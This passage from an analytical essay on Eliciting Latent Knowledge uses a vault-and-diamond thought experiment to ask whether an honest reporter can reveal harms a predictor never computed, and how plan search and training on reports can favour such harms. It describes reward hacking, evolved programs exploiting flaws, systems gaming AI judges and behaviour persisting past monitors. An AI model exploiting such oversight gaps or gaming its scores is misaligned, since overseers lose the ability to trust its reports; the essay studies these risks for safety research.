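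It is unclear whether a computation's beliefs include conclusions it never drew. In one of Christiano's examples, a program answers questions through a short series of deductions, and he ascribes to it the statements this process produces, which suggests that only drawn conclusions count. In another, a program simulates a room atom by atom, with two people called Alice and Bob in it. He says we could credit the program with everything the simulation's outcome implies, including a great deal about Alice and Bob, though he admits that this strains the notion of a reasonable ascription. But the program has at least simulated Alice and Bob up to the moment in question, so what remains is mostly translation, whereas the predictor has not simulated anything at 22:10. In the comments, Christiano adds that a computation is hard to dominate only because it "can do actual work that causes its beliefs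 to be accurate", and the predictor has done no work on the theft.

So the theft is probably not one of the predictor's beliefs, but the definition still seems to require the overseer to know about it. Let X be 1 if thieves take the diamond tonight and 0 otherwise, and let Φ be the information that the predictor is almost certain about the bolts, the battery and the thieves. An observer who trusts the predictor on those facts and has ordinary common sense will estimate X to be close to 1. The two sides of the equation must be equal, so the observer must also expect the overseer's estimate of X to be close to 1. An overseer that knew the three facts but had never combined them would therefore not meet the definition.

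This case fits Christiano's warning that a universal overseer must know any fact the observer knows, though he does not discuss a case like it. The requirement extends as far as the observer's own reasoning. It would cover the late theft, which takes one addition to work out, but might not cover a consequence that would take the observer a century to prove, because in the essay, people can be unsure about mathematics.

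This is what the owner would want, but nobody has shown how to build such an overseer. One of Christiano's candidates is a debate between AI systems with a human judge. He doubts that any of his practical candidates would be universal without further mechanisms. ELK would provide less, which may be part of its appeal as a research problem.

### Honesty over a causal model

The most formal account of ELK also covers the late theft, but for a less satisfying reason. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a network whose arrows show causal influence between variables, including an agent's decisions and rewards. They use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. Solving ELK means finding a training strategy for producing a capable agent that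 can answer questions about any variable and does so honestly.

They define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. Let Y be the variable in question and let o be everything the agent observes when it answers. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own causal model. An honest answer can be false. One of their examples is a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. When he ignores their correct report and gives the wrong decision, he is being honest.

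This definition does not require the agent to have calculated the probability. Let Y be whether thieves take the diamond at 22:10. If the agent's causal model includes the battery, the bolts and the thieves, with the right arrows between them, "yes" is the most probable value of Y. "Yes" is therefore the honest answer and "no" is dishonest, even if no part of the agent has ever computed what happens at 22:10.

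Friedl and colleagues mention in a footnote that an AI might know more than its questioners because it has more computing power and is better at drawing conclusions from the same model. They then set this possibility aside and assume that "all agents make optimal use of their world models", so an agent has no uncomputed consequences. They also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real world, so it must have one for the diamond's position at 22:10. This excludes the late theft case, in which the predictor has no such variable.

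These simplifications are normal for a first formal treatment, and Friedl and colleagues state them openly, but they make one of the paper's claims too strong. It says that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable, even for real agents with limited knowledge. This is plausible if honesty means reporting what one has concluded, but not if it means reporting whatever one's causal model makes most probable, because working that out can take an enormous amount of calculation. Christiano and colleagues point out how hard it can be to compute such probabilities in a large Bayes net. A referee who has accurate reports and understands the game correctly, but has no time to put the two together, might give the wrong decision in good faith and still count as dishonest under the definition.

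The definition is also too lenient in a way that would matter to the owner. Under it, an agent that thinks a theft is 40% likely answers honestly when it says "no", because no theft is still its best guess.

The impossibility in the title concerns the choice between an honest agent and one that says whatever its evaluator would believe, which is the human simulator in a more general form. The theorem has four conditions:

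- Training rewards the agent for agreeing with the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so for all the developers know it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof formalizes the argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. While the evaluator is always right, honesty and agreement with the evaluator earn the same reward, so an indifferent strategy may produce either agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is a simulator. This second result also requires some technical conditions, including that the agent's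 answer affects nothing in the environment except its reward.

The theorem shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee an honest agent, not that training one is impossible. It assumes indifference, so it doesn't apply to a strategy that favors the honest agent on some other basis, such as by inspecting the model's internal state. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction.

The theorem also has little bearing on the late theft. Every agent in it reasons perfectly, so a false "no" can come from poor information, a mistaken model of the world or the wrong goal, but never from an inference the agent did not make.

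### What the promise includes

As the problem statement is worded, ELK does not promise to cover the late theft if nothing in the answering model has worked it out. The marks of knowledge and the stated aim of narrow elicitation both support this reading. The accounts that would include the theft either set a higher standard for a different kind of system or assume that every agent reasons perfectly.

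Eliciting latent knowledge promises to reveal the photograph in the camera example. It also promises to reveal the three facts about the bolts, the battery and the thieves, if the owner thinks to ask about them. The promise covers the theft itself once the reporter has worked it out while answering, because the model then knows that "no" is a worse answer.

Some cases remain unclear, including one quite close to the original. The predictor could track the battery's charge by starting with a full battery at 21:50 and subtracting 5% a minute, or by dividing the time left until 22:10 by 20 minutes. Both methods give half charge at 22:00 and the same blinking lamp. But with the second method, the predictor calculates when the battery runs out and uses that time to produce every later frame. That makes the time a computed conclusion, and a reporter that denied it would break the promise. The predictor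 would still not have inferred that the bolts open or that the thieves take the diamond. So how much of the theft the promise covers may depend on which method the predictor uses, even though both give the same forecast.

The case of the general battery routine is also unclear. A reporter that found the routine's unused result and said the opposite would surely be dishonest, but a breaker could not prove this using the marks about the loss.

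The hardest cases are those where the predictor's conclusion takes a form nobody would call a belief. Christiano's essay describes a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers under many constraints and then reads its forecast from a single entry. Someone with the right key could read each of the other entries as the estimated probability of an event or a pair of events. Suppose the predictor worked like this and one entry corresponded to a theft at 22:10. The program would have calculated that number along with the others, and it might be accurate, but only someone with the key could tell that it was about a theft. Christiano would want an overseer to find the key. The ELK problem statement leaves the case open because it covers only what the model unambiguously knows. Christiano and colleagues accept this for now because they expect to have made significant progress by the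 time a proposed solution depends on such a case.

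## Whether a plan can exploit a harm that no one computed

ELK is not meant to reveal harms that the answering model has not computed. This would matter less if a planner could not exploit such harms. Searching through a huge number of plans is dangerous mainly because the search finds plans that make a bad outcome look good. There is a plausible argument that any such trick has to appear in the predictor's state, where an honest reporter can find it.

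### The argument from optimisation

The argument has four steps:

1. The planner chooses a harmful plan over a safe one because the harm raises the plan's score.
2. The planner gets the score from the forecast.
3. So the forecast depends on the harm.
4. So the predictor has computed the harm, and an honest reporter can tell the owner about it.

Christiano and colleagues rely on something like this for tampering with sensors, though they do not extend it to every harm.

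The argument works for the camera case. Suppose a plan's score is the percentage chance that the diamond will appear to be on its pedestal for the whole hour. A plan to fight off the thief works nine times in ten, so it scores 90. A plan to let in a thief with no photograph scores close to 0. A plan to let in a thief who has a photograph, and who nearly always puts it in front of the camera in time, scores 99, so the planner chooses it.

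Without the photograph, that plan would also score close to 0. The score comes from the forecast, so the forecast depends on the photograph, and the predictor must have represented it. When the owner asks whether the video shows what is happening in the room, an honest reporter answers "no".

The plan scores higher because of the photograph, not because the diamond is lost, so the argument shows only that the predictor computed the deception. The deception alone is enough reason for the owner to reject the plan.

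### When the harm and the reward share a cause

In the late theft case, the planner can prefer the harmful plan for a reason that has nothing to do with the theft. Suppose there is an electricity meter in the corner of the picture, and people give a forecast a slightly higher rating if the meter turns slowly. A plan that keeps the bolts on the mains all night scores 90. A plan that switches them to the battery at 21:50 saves some power and scores 92, so the planner chooses that one. The switch has two separate effects:

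- The meter turns more slowly, which raises the score.
- The battery runs out at 22:10, the bolts open and the thieves take the diamond.

If a guard walks in on the thieves at 22:05, the diamond is safe and the plan still scores 92. If the bolts stay on the mains, the score drops to 90. The score therefore depends on the switch, which causes both the saving and the theft, but not on the theft itself, so the argument fails at its first step.

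Still, the predictor must have computed whatever made this plan score higher than its rivals. The owner could ask why it scored higher than the runner-up, and an honest reporter would answer that it uses less power. That sounds harmless, but if the owner then asked how the plan saves power, the reporter would soon mention the battery. This is a much better way to find the problem than asking about every component in turn.

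However, it works only for parts of the plan that affect the score. The search may have started from a plan that happened to use the battery, and kept that part because it didn't lower the score. If there were no meter in the picture, the two plans would score the same, and the owner would have no difference to ask about.

The planner's search can make late thefts more common than they would be in plans that people draw up, even though it doesn't select for them. Power saved before 22:00 adds to the score, but charge left in the battery at 22:00 does not. If charging the battery for a whole night makes the meter turn faster than charging it for 20 minutes, the planner will charge it for 20 minutes. It will do the same with anything else that is useful only after 22:00 and lowers the score before then. A person would probably keep a margin out of habit, but the planner will keep one only if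 the score rewards it.

A score that looked further ahead would reduce this problem. In Christiano and colleagues' rough plan for using ELK, the AI has to keep options open for people's future selves, who make the later judgements, and by that standard a charged battery is worth something at 22:00. But such a score depends on a prediction of what the owner will say tomorrow morning. A predictor that has not worked out the theft will wrongly predict a satisfied owner, and the plan will score well despite the theft.

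### Plans that work for reasons nobody knows

A harm can also raise the score without anybody having worked out why. Suppose a network security administrator judges each setting by how many attacks her detector reports. She tries ten settings. One happens to disable the detector, so the reports fall to zero and she keeps that setting. Her choice results entirely from the detector being broken, though nobody has computed that it is broken.

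Someone who reasons their way to a plan usually knows why it should work, but someone who tries many plans and keeps the best may not. The more plans they try, the less their understanding limits what they find.

Researchers who breed programs by random variation and selection have often seen this happen. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects their stories. In one, programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, with five in a row to win. One evolved program made moves absurdly far away. Its opponents expanded their internal picture of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the evolved program won by default without needing any representation of memory or crashing.

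Adrian Thompson did something similar with hardware in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He evolved a configuration for a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and tested every candidate on the real chip. Some cells in the final circuit had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. The evolved circuit relied on some physical property of the chip that no designer had used and no part of the search described.

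In both cases the score came from a real trial. The opponents' computers actually crashed, so selection could reward the crash without anyone predicting it. The vault's planner, however, tests its plans inside the predictor, so it can be rewarded only for effects that the forecast includes. The argument from optimisation may therefore still hold even if the search is completely blind, provided the predictor supplies the scores.

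It no longer holds if part of the planner learned from real nights. Suppose a component that suggests plans gets a reward whenever the recorded footage looks calm until 22:00. On nights when the bolts are switched to the battery, thieves who know about the battery wait for the bolts to open. On other nights they force the door at 21:40, in full view of the camera. Training will then strengthen the habit of switching to the battery, and the habit earns reward because it gives the thieves a better opportunity later. The component has in effect learned to give up the diamond in exchange for calm footage until 22:00, though no part of it represents that exchange.

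How the developers compute the reward matters here. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano distinguished rewards that people settle before they see an action's result from rewards that can depend on the result. He said he usually imagines the first kind. With those, a trick that works gets no reward unless somebody expected it to do good. This would stop the component from learning its habit from quiet footage, but people could still reward the switch to the battery because they expect it to save power. They would also have to give up actions that work but that nobody can explain yet, which could make the system less capable than its competitors.

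### How little a predictor may need to compute

Even when the forecast does depend on the harm, the predictor may have computed very little about it. Suppose command 17 freezes the camera so that it repeats its last frame for an hour. From many nights of examples, the predictor has learned to forecast a repeat of the last frame after command 17. That forecast is correct, and a planner might well choose a plan that includes the command, because nothing that happens in the room can then spoil the picture.

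The frozen camera is a computed conclusion in the sense used here. A feature inside the predictor turns on when the camera freezes, and the later frames it predicts depend on that feature. A direct translator could reasonably translate the feature as "the video no longer shows the room", and the owner would reject the plan. But the predictor doesn't need to represent anything that happens in the room after the freeze, including a theft, so the reporter could warn the owner about the video and have no information about the diamond.

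Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor might use simple heuristics and correlations, and different models for different situations. Rules like the one for command 17 therefore seem likely. They are least worrying when they concern the camera, because a broken link between the room and the picture is what the owner most needs to hear about.

An honest reporter may also describe some harms as chance even though the predictor has computed them. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number and he replies "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since the people asking have no better model of how Bob picks a number. They add that ELK "doesn't let us distinguish" noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

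Optimisation can guarantee that the predictor computed a plan's effect, but narrow elicitation may still not reveal it, and a planner could use this gap. Suppose a guard decides at random each hour whether to check the vault or the corridor, and a plan produces electrical noise that tips him towards the corridor. The search picked this plan for its effect on the guard, which the predictor computed. When the owner asks why the guard went to the corridor, the reporter may still answer that he just happened to.

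### Forecasts that are wrong

A planner can also score well by finding the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor's training data doesn't show the vault in very cold weather, and the predictor doesn't model the bolts becoming brittle. If a plan chills the room to save power, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will be on its pedestal at 22:00. In reality, the thieves break the bolts at 21:30 and the camera records them.

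In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and then trained a controller to play inside the imitation. In some runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing. In the least random version of the imitation, a controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps, but it averaged only 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random averaged 210. Adding randomness to the imitation made its mistakes harder to exploit, and the best controller trained that way averaged 1,092 steps in the real game.

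Nobody computed the danger in the chilled vault case either, but the reason is different. The predictor lacks a fact about cold metal, so it predicts that the diamond will be safe, and an honest reporter will repeat that prediction. In the late theft case, the predictor has all the facts it needs and every frame of its forecast is correct.

| | The chilled vault | The late theft |
|---|---|---|
| Is the forecast correct up to 22:00? | No | Yes |
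| Does the predictor represent the facts that lead to the theft? | No, it has no information about brittle bolts | Yes |
| Would comparing the forecast with the recorded footage reveal the problem? | Yes, at 21:30 | No |
| Would more reasoning from the same facts reveal it? | No | Yes |

Developers can find wrong forecasts by carrying out plans in safe conditions and checking the footage, and then train on the mistakes they find. But in the late theft case, this check will show that the predictor was right about every pixel. A high accuracy score for the hour until 22:00 therefore doesn't show whether the predictor draws the inferences that matter afterwards.

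Searching over many plans makes wrong forecasts a bigger problem than their average frequency suggests. If a predictor is too optimistic about one plan in 10,000, a person who picks a single plan will probably never notice. A planner's search over a million plans will include about a hundred of these, and one of them may well come out on top because its score is inflated. The argument fails at its first step here too, because the plan's score is raised by the predictor's failure to foresee the theft, not by the theft itself.

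### Where somebody may have worked out the harm

"No one computed the harm" can mean several things, because someone or something other than the predictor might have computed it. Any of the following could explain the late theft.

| Place | How it might have worked out the late theft | Does the reporter read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor, on this input | It adds 20 minutes to 21:50 in order to forecast how long the thieves will wait | Yes |
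| The planner | A learned component favours plans that delay thefts until after 22:00 | Only if its developers connect the reporter to the planner as well |
| The training process | Many nights of reward built up a habit of using the battery | No, only the resulting habit is left |
| An outside adversary | The thieves sold the owner a battery that lasts 20 minutes | Only as far as the predictor models what the thieves are thinking |

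ELK's reporter reads the predictor's state on the plan in question. If the planner is a brute-force search, there is little else to read, because the search stores only plans and their scores. Even if it tests a billion plans, it never represents why the best one scored highest.

A planner with learned components is different. In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano described a design in which a planning AI and a supervising AI are two outputs of the same model, and training shapes the model's internal state to serve both. He wanted the supervisor's answers to be "at least as correct" as the planner's implicit beliefs. By "implicit" he seems to mean what the planner uses without stating it, rather than Levesque's sense of everything that follows from its beliefs. This supervisor should report a late theft if the planner favoured the battery because it expected one. But if the planner had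 no such expectation, the supervisor could match its beliefs perfectly without reporting the theft.

Christiano also agreed that a trained model that can use even pencil and paper may do kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the model. He said the combined system might "deliberately and creatively" disempower everyone without any internal representation of that fact. Alfour added that this could happen by accident from the network's point of view.

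In the vault example, the planner might keep a notebook. It writes that battery plans score well, then reads that note and adds that batteries with little charge score even better, and continues until it has a plan that leaves the bolts shut for exactly as long as the camera is recording. Each step might be a small, innocuous calculation. A reporter that read the model's state at any one step would find only that step, so the owner would do better to read the notebook, though even that might not contain the word "theft".

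Training is harder to inspect than a notebook because it has finished by the time anyone asks a question. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes the computations inside an agent's network, but the resulting agent need not be trying to get reward. For example, the component that learned to use the battery was trained in a way that favoured late thefts over early ones, but it may contain only a tendency to flip a switch.

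Something similar can happen when an overseer inspects an agent for signs of an attack. The agent may think about an unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training then rewards that way of thinking, although the agent never thought about deceiving anybody. Saved copies of the model from earlier in training might show when the tendency appeared and what training was rewarding at that point, which would be a clue to why it appeared. Developers would have to find that clue themselves, because a reporter attached to the finished model has no access to it.

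Finally, the thieves may have worked out everything. If they know that the owner approves plans based on a forecast that ends at 22:00, they have good reason to plan a theft for 22:10, and they might also sell the owner the battery. The harm then results from deliberate optimisation, all of it done by people who have no reporter attached to them.

Still, the predictor may have to follow some of the thieves' reasoning. To forecast that they will stand still for ten minutes instead of forcing a door, it may need to work out that they expect the bolts to open at 22:10. If it does this by adding 20 minutes to 21:50, as the thieves would, then it has computed the time, although it represents it as the thieves' belief. An honest reporter could then answer "What are they waiting for?" much more helpfully than "Will the diamond be stolen tonight?" But the predictor might instead have learned only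 that thieves tend to stand still once the lamp changes colour.

### What an informed overseer would know

The idea that an overseer should know what its agent knows about an action is older than ELK and is called informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes a weaker agent A that produces an action y and a stronger agent B that rewards A. The goal is for A to maximise some value U(y), but the reward can only be B's estimate of that value, B(y). If B's estimate uses everything A knows about the action, A does best by pursuing U. But A "may think thoughts B does not" while choosing y.

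One of the examples uses a one-way function, O, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. B wants a string that was not made by applying O to 111 followed by some short string x. A is supposed to pick its string at random. If A instead chooses an x and computes O(111x), B can't distinguish the result from a random string, even though B is cleverer than A. A knows the string is bad because A computed it from 111x.

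This example suits the argument from optimisation because the bad outcome almost never happens by accident. Suppose that O outputs 256-bit strings and x has 37 bits. There are then about 137 billion bad strings, and a random string has roughly a 1 in 10⁶⁶ chance of being one of them. If A produces one, we can be confident that something computed it on purpose. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a photograph that matches the room well enough to deceive a camera for an hour.

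A flat battery, by contrast, can happen without anyone aiming for it. If one battery plan in ten leaves the bolts without power before morning, a planner that picks battery plans for their low power use will pick some of those. How much we can infer from a harm about its origin depends on how often it would have happened anyway.

Arbital proposes letting B see A's thoughts as well as the action, which requires B to understand how A's mind works. This is close to what ELK tries to do. It would solve the problem in the one-way function example, where A has thought of x. In the late theft case, the planner and the predictor may never have thought about the theft, so an overseer who knew everything they knew would still have to work out that the theft would follow.

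A commenter on the entry points out that its examples also differ in what the agent can prove. An agent that has filled in part of a Sudoku can prove that its action is good by showing the complete solution. With the forbidden strings, there is no short proof that an action is good, only a short proof that it is bad, and the overseer has to find a way to get the agent to produce it. The late theft also has a short proof, which combines the facts about the bolts, the battery and the thieves, but incentives to reveal a proof are little use when nobody has put it together.

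### When optimisation does ensure that the predictor computed the harm

The argument from optimisation is sound if four conditions hold together:

- **The harm, or something that conceals it, raises the score itself.** Changing only that part of the story would lower the score. A cause that the harm shares with something people reward does not qualify.
- **The score comes from the predictor's forecast for this plan.** If the preference for the plan comes from earlier trials in the real world, the world may have supplied an effect that no model represents.
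- **The forecast is correct about the effect.** Otherwise the planner may be profiting from a mistake.
- **The predictor gets the effect right by tracking the harm or its concealment.** A rule about which frames follow which commands may be enough for the forecast and still contain very little for a reporter to translate.

Even then, the owner gets a useful answer only if the reporter is honest and people have the concepts to understand the harm.

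The owner cannot check the first condition for a harm they have not thought of, because the check consists of imagining the same plan without that harm. But they can rely on the condition being met by any plan that scores well by making the camera show something false before 22:00, whatever the method. This covers most of what worried Christiano and colleagues about a powerful search. It also favours the limited guarantee, because a planner optimised to produce good pictures will find false ones more often as it improves.

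This protection stops at the end of the scored hour. If a correct forecast shows the diamond disappearing at 21:30, the plan gets a low score and the planner drops it. If the plan hides the disappearance, the predictor has to compute the hiding. A disappearance at 22:10, after the hour ends, doesn't lower the plan's score, so the planner has no reason to avoid or hide it.

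## How approving plans by the report favours harms that were never worked out

A planner that gains nothing from a late theft can still choose a plan that leads to one. To see how often this might happen, suppose somebody has solved ELK, so the reporter honestly reports every harm the predictor has computed. The owner rejects every plan with a reported harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the owner's questions never prompt a new calculation, so the reporter never mentions an uncomputed harm.

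### A million plans

The planner proposes 1,000,000 plans. The predictor has computed a harm in 10,000 of them. Another 1,000 lead to a harm it has not computed, and the remaining 989,000 are harmless. All figures in this example are invented.

The owner's rule removes the 10,000 plans with a reported harm. Of the 990,000 left, 1,000 are harmful, so a plan picked at random would now have about a 0.10% chance of being harmful, down from 1.1%.

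But the planner ranks plans by score. Suppose plans with an uncomputed harm tend to score well, perhaps because the battery that saves power on camera fails afterwards, so that the ranking keeps 5% of these plans and only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Computed harm | Uncomputed harm | No harm | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 10,000 | 1,000 | 989,000 | 1.1% |
| After the owner's rule | 0 | 1,000 | 989,000 | 0.10% |
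| After the ranking | 0 | 50 | 989 | **4.8%** |

The shortlist has 1,039 plans, of which 50 are harmful. That is about 4.8%, up from 0.10% before the ranking, and the share rises only because harmful plans are more likely to score highly. If the ranking kept 0.105% of harmful plans and 0.105% of harmless ones, the shortlist would still have about 1,039 plans, but on average only one would be harmful. With equal fractions kept, the share would stay at 0.10% however strict the ranking became. If harmful plans tended to score badly, the share would fall.

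The owner is still better off with the rule. If the 10,000 plans with a computed harm scored as well as the 1,000 with an uncomputed one, then without the rule the ranking would keep 500 of those 10,000 as well, and 550 of the 1,539 plans on the shortlist (36%) would be harmful.

However, the only harmful plans left after the rule are those whose harms the predictor never computed, which were one in eleven of the harmful plans at the start. The reporter has no harm to report for any plan on the shortlist, so the owner learns nothing by asking it again. The ranking then makes the remaining harmful plans more common.

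### The Price equation

Odds are the quickest way to check the result. After the owner's rule, the odds of harm are 1 to 989. The ranking keeps a harmful plan 50 times as often as a harmless one, so the odds become 50 to 989.

The general formula comes from evolutionary biology, where George Price used it to describe how selection changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it and points out that it applies to any two collections of things, living or not. Let z be 1 for a harmful plan and 0 for a harmless one, so that the average of z is the harmful share. Let w be the chance that a plan survives the ranking, and let w̄ be the average of w. Then:

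change in harmful share = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when harmful plans survive more often than harmless ones. In the example:

- Mean survival is 1,039 / 990,000, or about 0.00105.
- The average of w × z is 50 / 990,000, or about 0.0000505.
- The product of the two averages is about 0.0000011, so the covariance is about 0.0000494.
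- Dividing by mean survival gives 0.0471, a rise of 4.71 percentage points.

Adding this to the original 0.10% gives 4.81%, which matches the count. When the ranking treats both groups alike, the covariance is zero and the share does not change.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict how many harmful plans a real ranking would keep. Gardner discusses critics who compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals. He replies that this is useful to somebody who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. Similarly, the owner can use the equation to identify what to measure. The owner can't calculate the covariance for harms that nobody has worked out, but records of past nights might show whether plans that ended in a late theft had scored unusually well.

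The covariance also depends on how strict the ranking is. Suppose the scores of harmless plans follow a bell curve, and the scores of plans with an uncomputed harm follow the same curve moved up by 1.45 standard deviations. A cut-off that keeps 0.1% of the harmless plans then keeps 5% of the harmful ones, as in the example. Moving the cut-off changes the result a lot:

| Harmless plans kept | Plans with an uncomputed harm kept | Harmful share of the shortlist |
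|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.24% | 20% |

The harmful plans have the same advantage in every row, but this advantage leads to more harm when the planner is more selective, because a small advantage matters most among the highest scores. Other distributions could behave differently, so the table shows only that this can happen.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related effect in decision analysis. Somebody who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, which is also the expected disappointment.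 With a million such options it would be almost 5.

The effect weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when true values are one standard deviation apart, not the 0.22 they first published, and at 0.07 when the values are three standard deviations apart.

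People often use one model both to choose a policy and to judge how well it will work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this overstates the benefits. The vault's owner does something similar by relying on the forecast that put the plan at the top of the ranking.

But the late theft case is not quite an instance of the curse. Random errors are automatically linked to the estimates, because an option whose error happens to be positive gets a higher estimate. Ignoring everything after 22:00 doesn't automatically link a plan's score to late theft. If late thefts were equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring plans, the top plan would be no more likely than any other to end in one. The owner needs another reason to expect the link, such as the battery that both saves power and runs out.

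The usual remedy also may not change which plan the owner chooses. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which in effect move each estimate towards what the owner expected before the analysis. This gives the owner a more realistic idea of how good the winning plan is. But if every estimate is equally unreliable and the owner expected the same from every plan, all the estimates move the same fraction of the way towards the same value, and the same plan still wins. The correction changes the choice only if the owner knows that some kinds of plan, such as those that use batteries, deserve less trust than others.

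### What happens when systems optimise a learned score

Like the vault's designers, language-model developers score outputs with a reward model, which predicts people's judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other models to imitate it. As they optimised outputs for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

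The most recent measurements concern how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained imitations with 0.6 to 4 billion, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two responses. They then had each imitation pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt and checked the choice against the gold model. The greatest improvement they could achieve grew roughly as

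√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system's outputs from where they started. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks making the outputs worse. More feedback helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%. For the vault, this would mean that collecting 500 times as many human ratings justifies only a moderately harder search.

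Aouad and colleagues found that their results closely match those of a simple selection problem in which someone uses noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve. The optimiser's curse arises in much the same setting.

A faulty score does not always lead to a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so picking the top one does no damage. The damage depends on whether optimisation favours the outputs that the score overrates, which is the covariance condition again.

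These experiments are good evidence that strong selection on a learned score can make results worse. They are weaker evidence about uncomputed harms, because none of them filters outputs with an honest reporter, and the gold model can only penalise faults it detects. If it had rated forecasts that covered the vault only until 22:00, it too would have given full marks despite the late theft.

### Training on the reports

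Choosing once from a fixed pool changes how common harmful plans are, but it doesn't change the plans or what the predictor works out about them. The full Price equation has a second term for changes in the individual members of the population. In the example this term is zero, because the ranking doesn't alter the plans that survive it. Training on the owner's decisions, by contrast, changes the planner, the predictor or both.

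Suppose the predictor starts with the general routine for working out when a battery will run out, and in this version it goes on to infer the theft. As before, the plan scores 90 on the mains and 92 on the battery, but now a rejected plan earns nothing, and the developers train the whole system to earn more from approved plans.

| What the system does | Honest report | Owner's decision | Reward |
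|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bolts on the mains | No harm | Approves | 90 |
| Uses the battery and infers the theft | Theft | Rejects | 0 |
| Uses the battery and does not infer the theft | No harm computed | Approves | **92** |

The system gets the most reward when it uses the battery without inferring the theft. Training for accuracy on this night's footage doesn't favour keeping that inference either. The reporter is honest throughout. This differs from wilful blindness, in which a person suspects something and avoids finding out, because no part of the system needs to represent the aim of staying ignorant.

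Training only the planner would be safer in one respect, because the predictor would keep the inferences it already makes. But the planner could still learn which harms the predictor misses. If the predictor models batteries but not leaking cylinders of compressed air, training on approvals will gradually lead the planner to hold the bolts shut with compressed air. A developer who keeps redesigning the planner until the owner rejects fewer plans may produce the same result by hand.

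The effect might be small. Without the battery routine, the predictor would probably be less accurate on nights when a battery runs out on camera. It might also be easier for training to avoid batteries than to remove one inference from a large network. The size of the effect depends largely on how heavily the developers weight approvals against accurate footage. They could avoid rewarding the predictor for missing the theft by training it only on footage, not on the owner's decisions.

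The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why it matters whether a test is used for selection or for training. If someone asks people to translate a phrase into French until one of them succeeds, the person who succeeds probably speaks French. But if the tester instead puts up a poster promising a million pounds to the first person who asks for it in French, a passer-by who speaks no French can look up the words and take the money, so passing this test is almost no evidence of speaking French. The post also notes that a weak test achieves little even when it is used only for selection. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as others to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

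A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers can't keep every useful measure out of training, because many already overlap with the training objective. It recommends using some in training and holding others in reserve. The owner's reports seem worth holding in reserve, because they are the main evidence about what the predictor has computed.

There is only indirect evidence that training on reports leads systems not to draw harmful conclusions. In the nearest case, *Better Call Reward* (2026), training rewarded a legal model for surface features of a good answer and did not penalise it for failing to commit to one. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and hardly ever committed to an answer. Its reward rose but its correctness did not. The paper also proves that a non-committal policy is optimal under such a reward. Training therefore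 favoured answers without conclusions, but the model may still have reached conclusions internally and left them out, in which case an honest reporter could reveal them.

Wahi describes a case in which a revised prompt, with no change to the model's parameters, raised the rate at which an AI judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did this mainly by getting the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Studies of models trained against a monitor have also found that unwanted behaviour can continue after the monitor stops detecting it. These findings make it plausible that training would exploit a gap in the reports. They don't establish that training would do so by removing an inference, which could happen even with a perfectly honest reporter.

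Even if training did remove the inference, the system might make it again later. *truth and advantage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI trained to avoid considering the shape of the Earth, and argues that it will probably come across some trace of the truth after deployment. In the vault example, the system might work out the theft at 22:05, after the owner has approved the plan.

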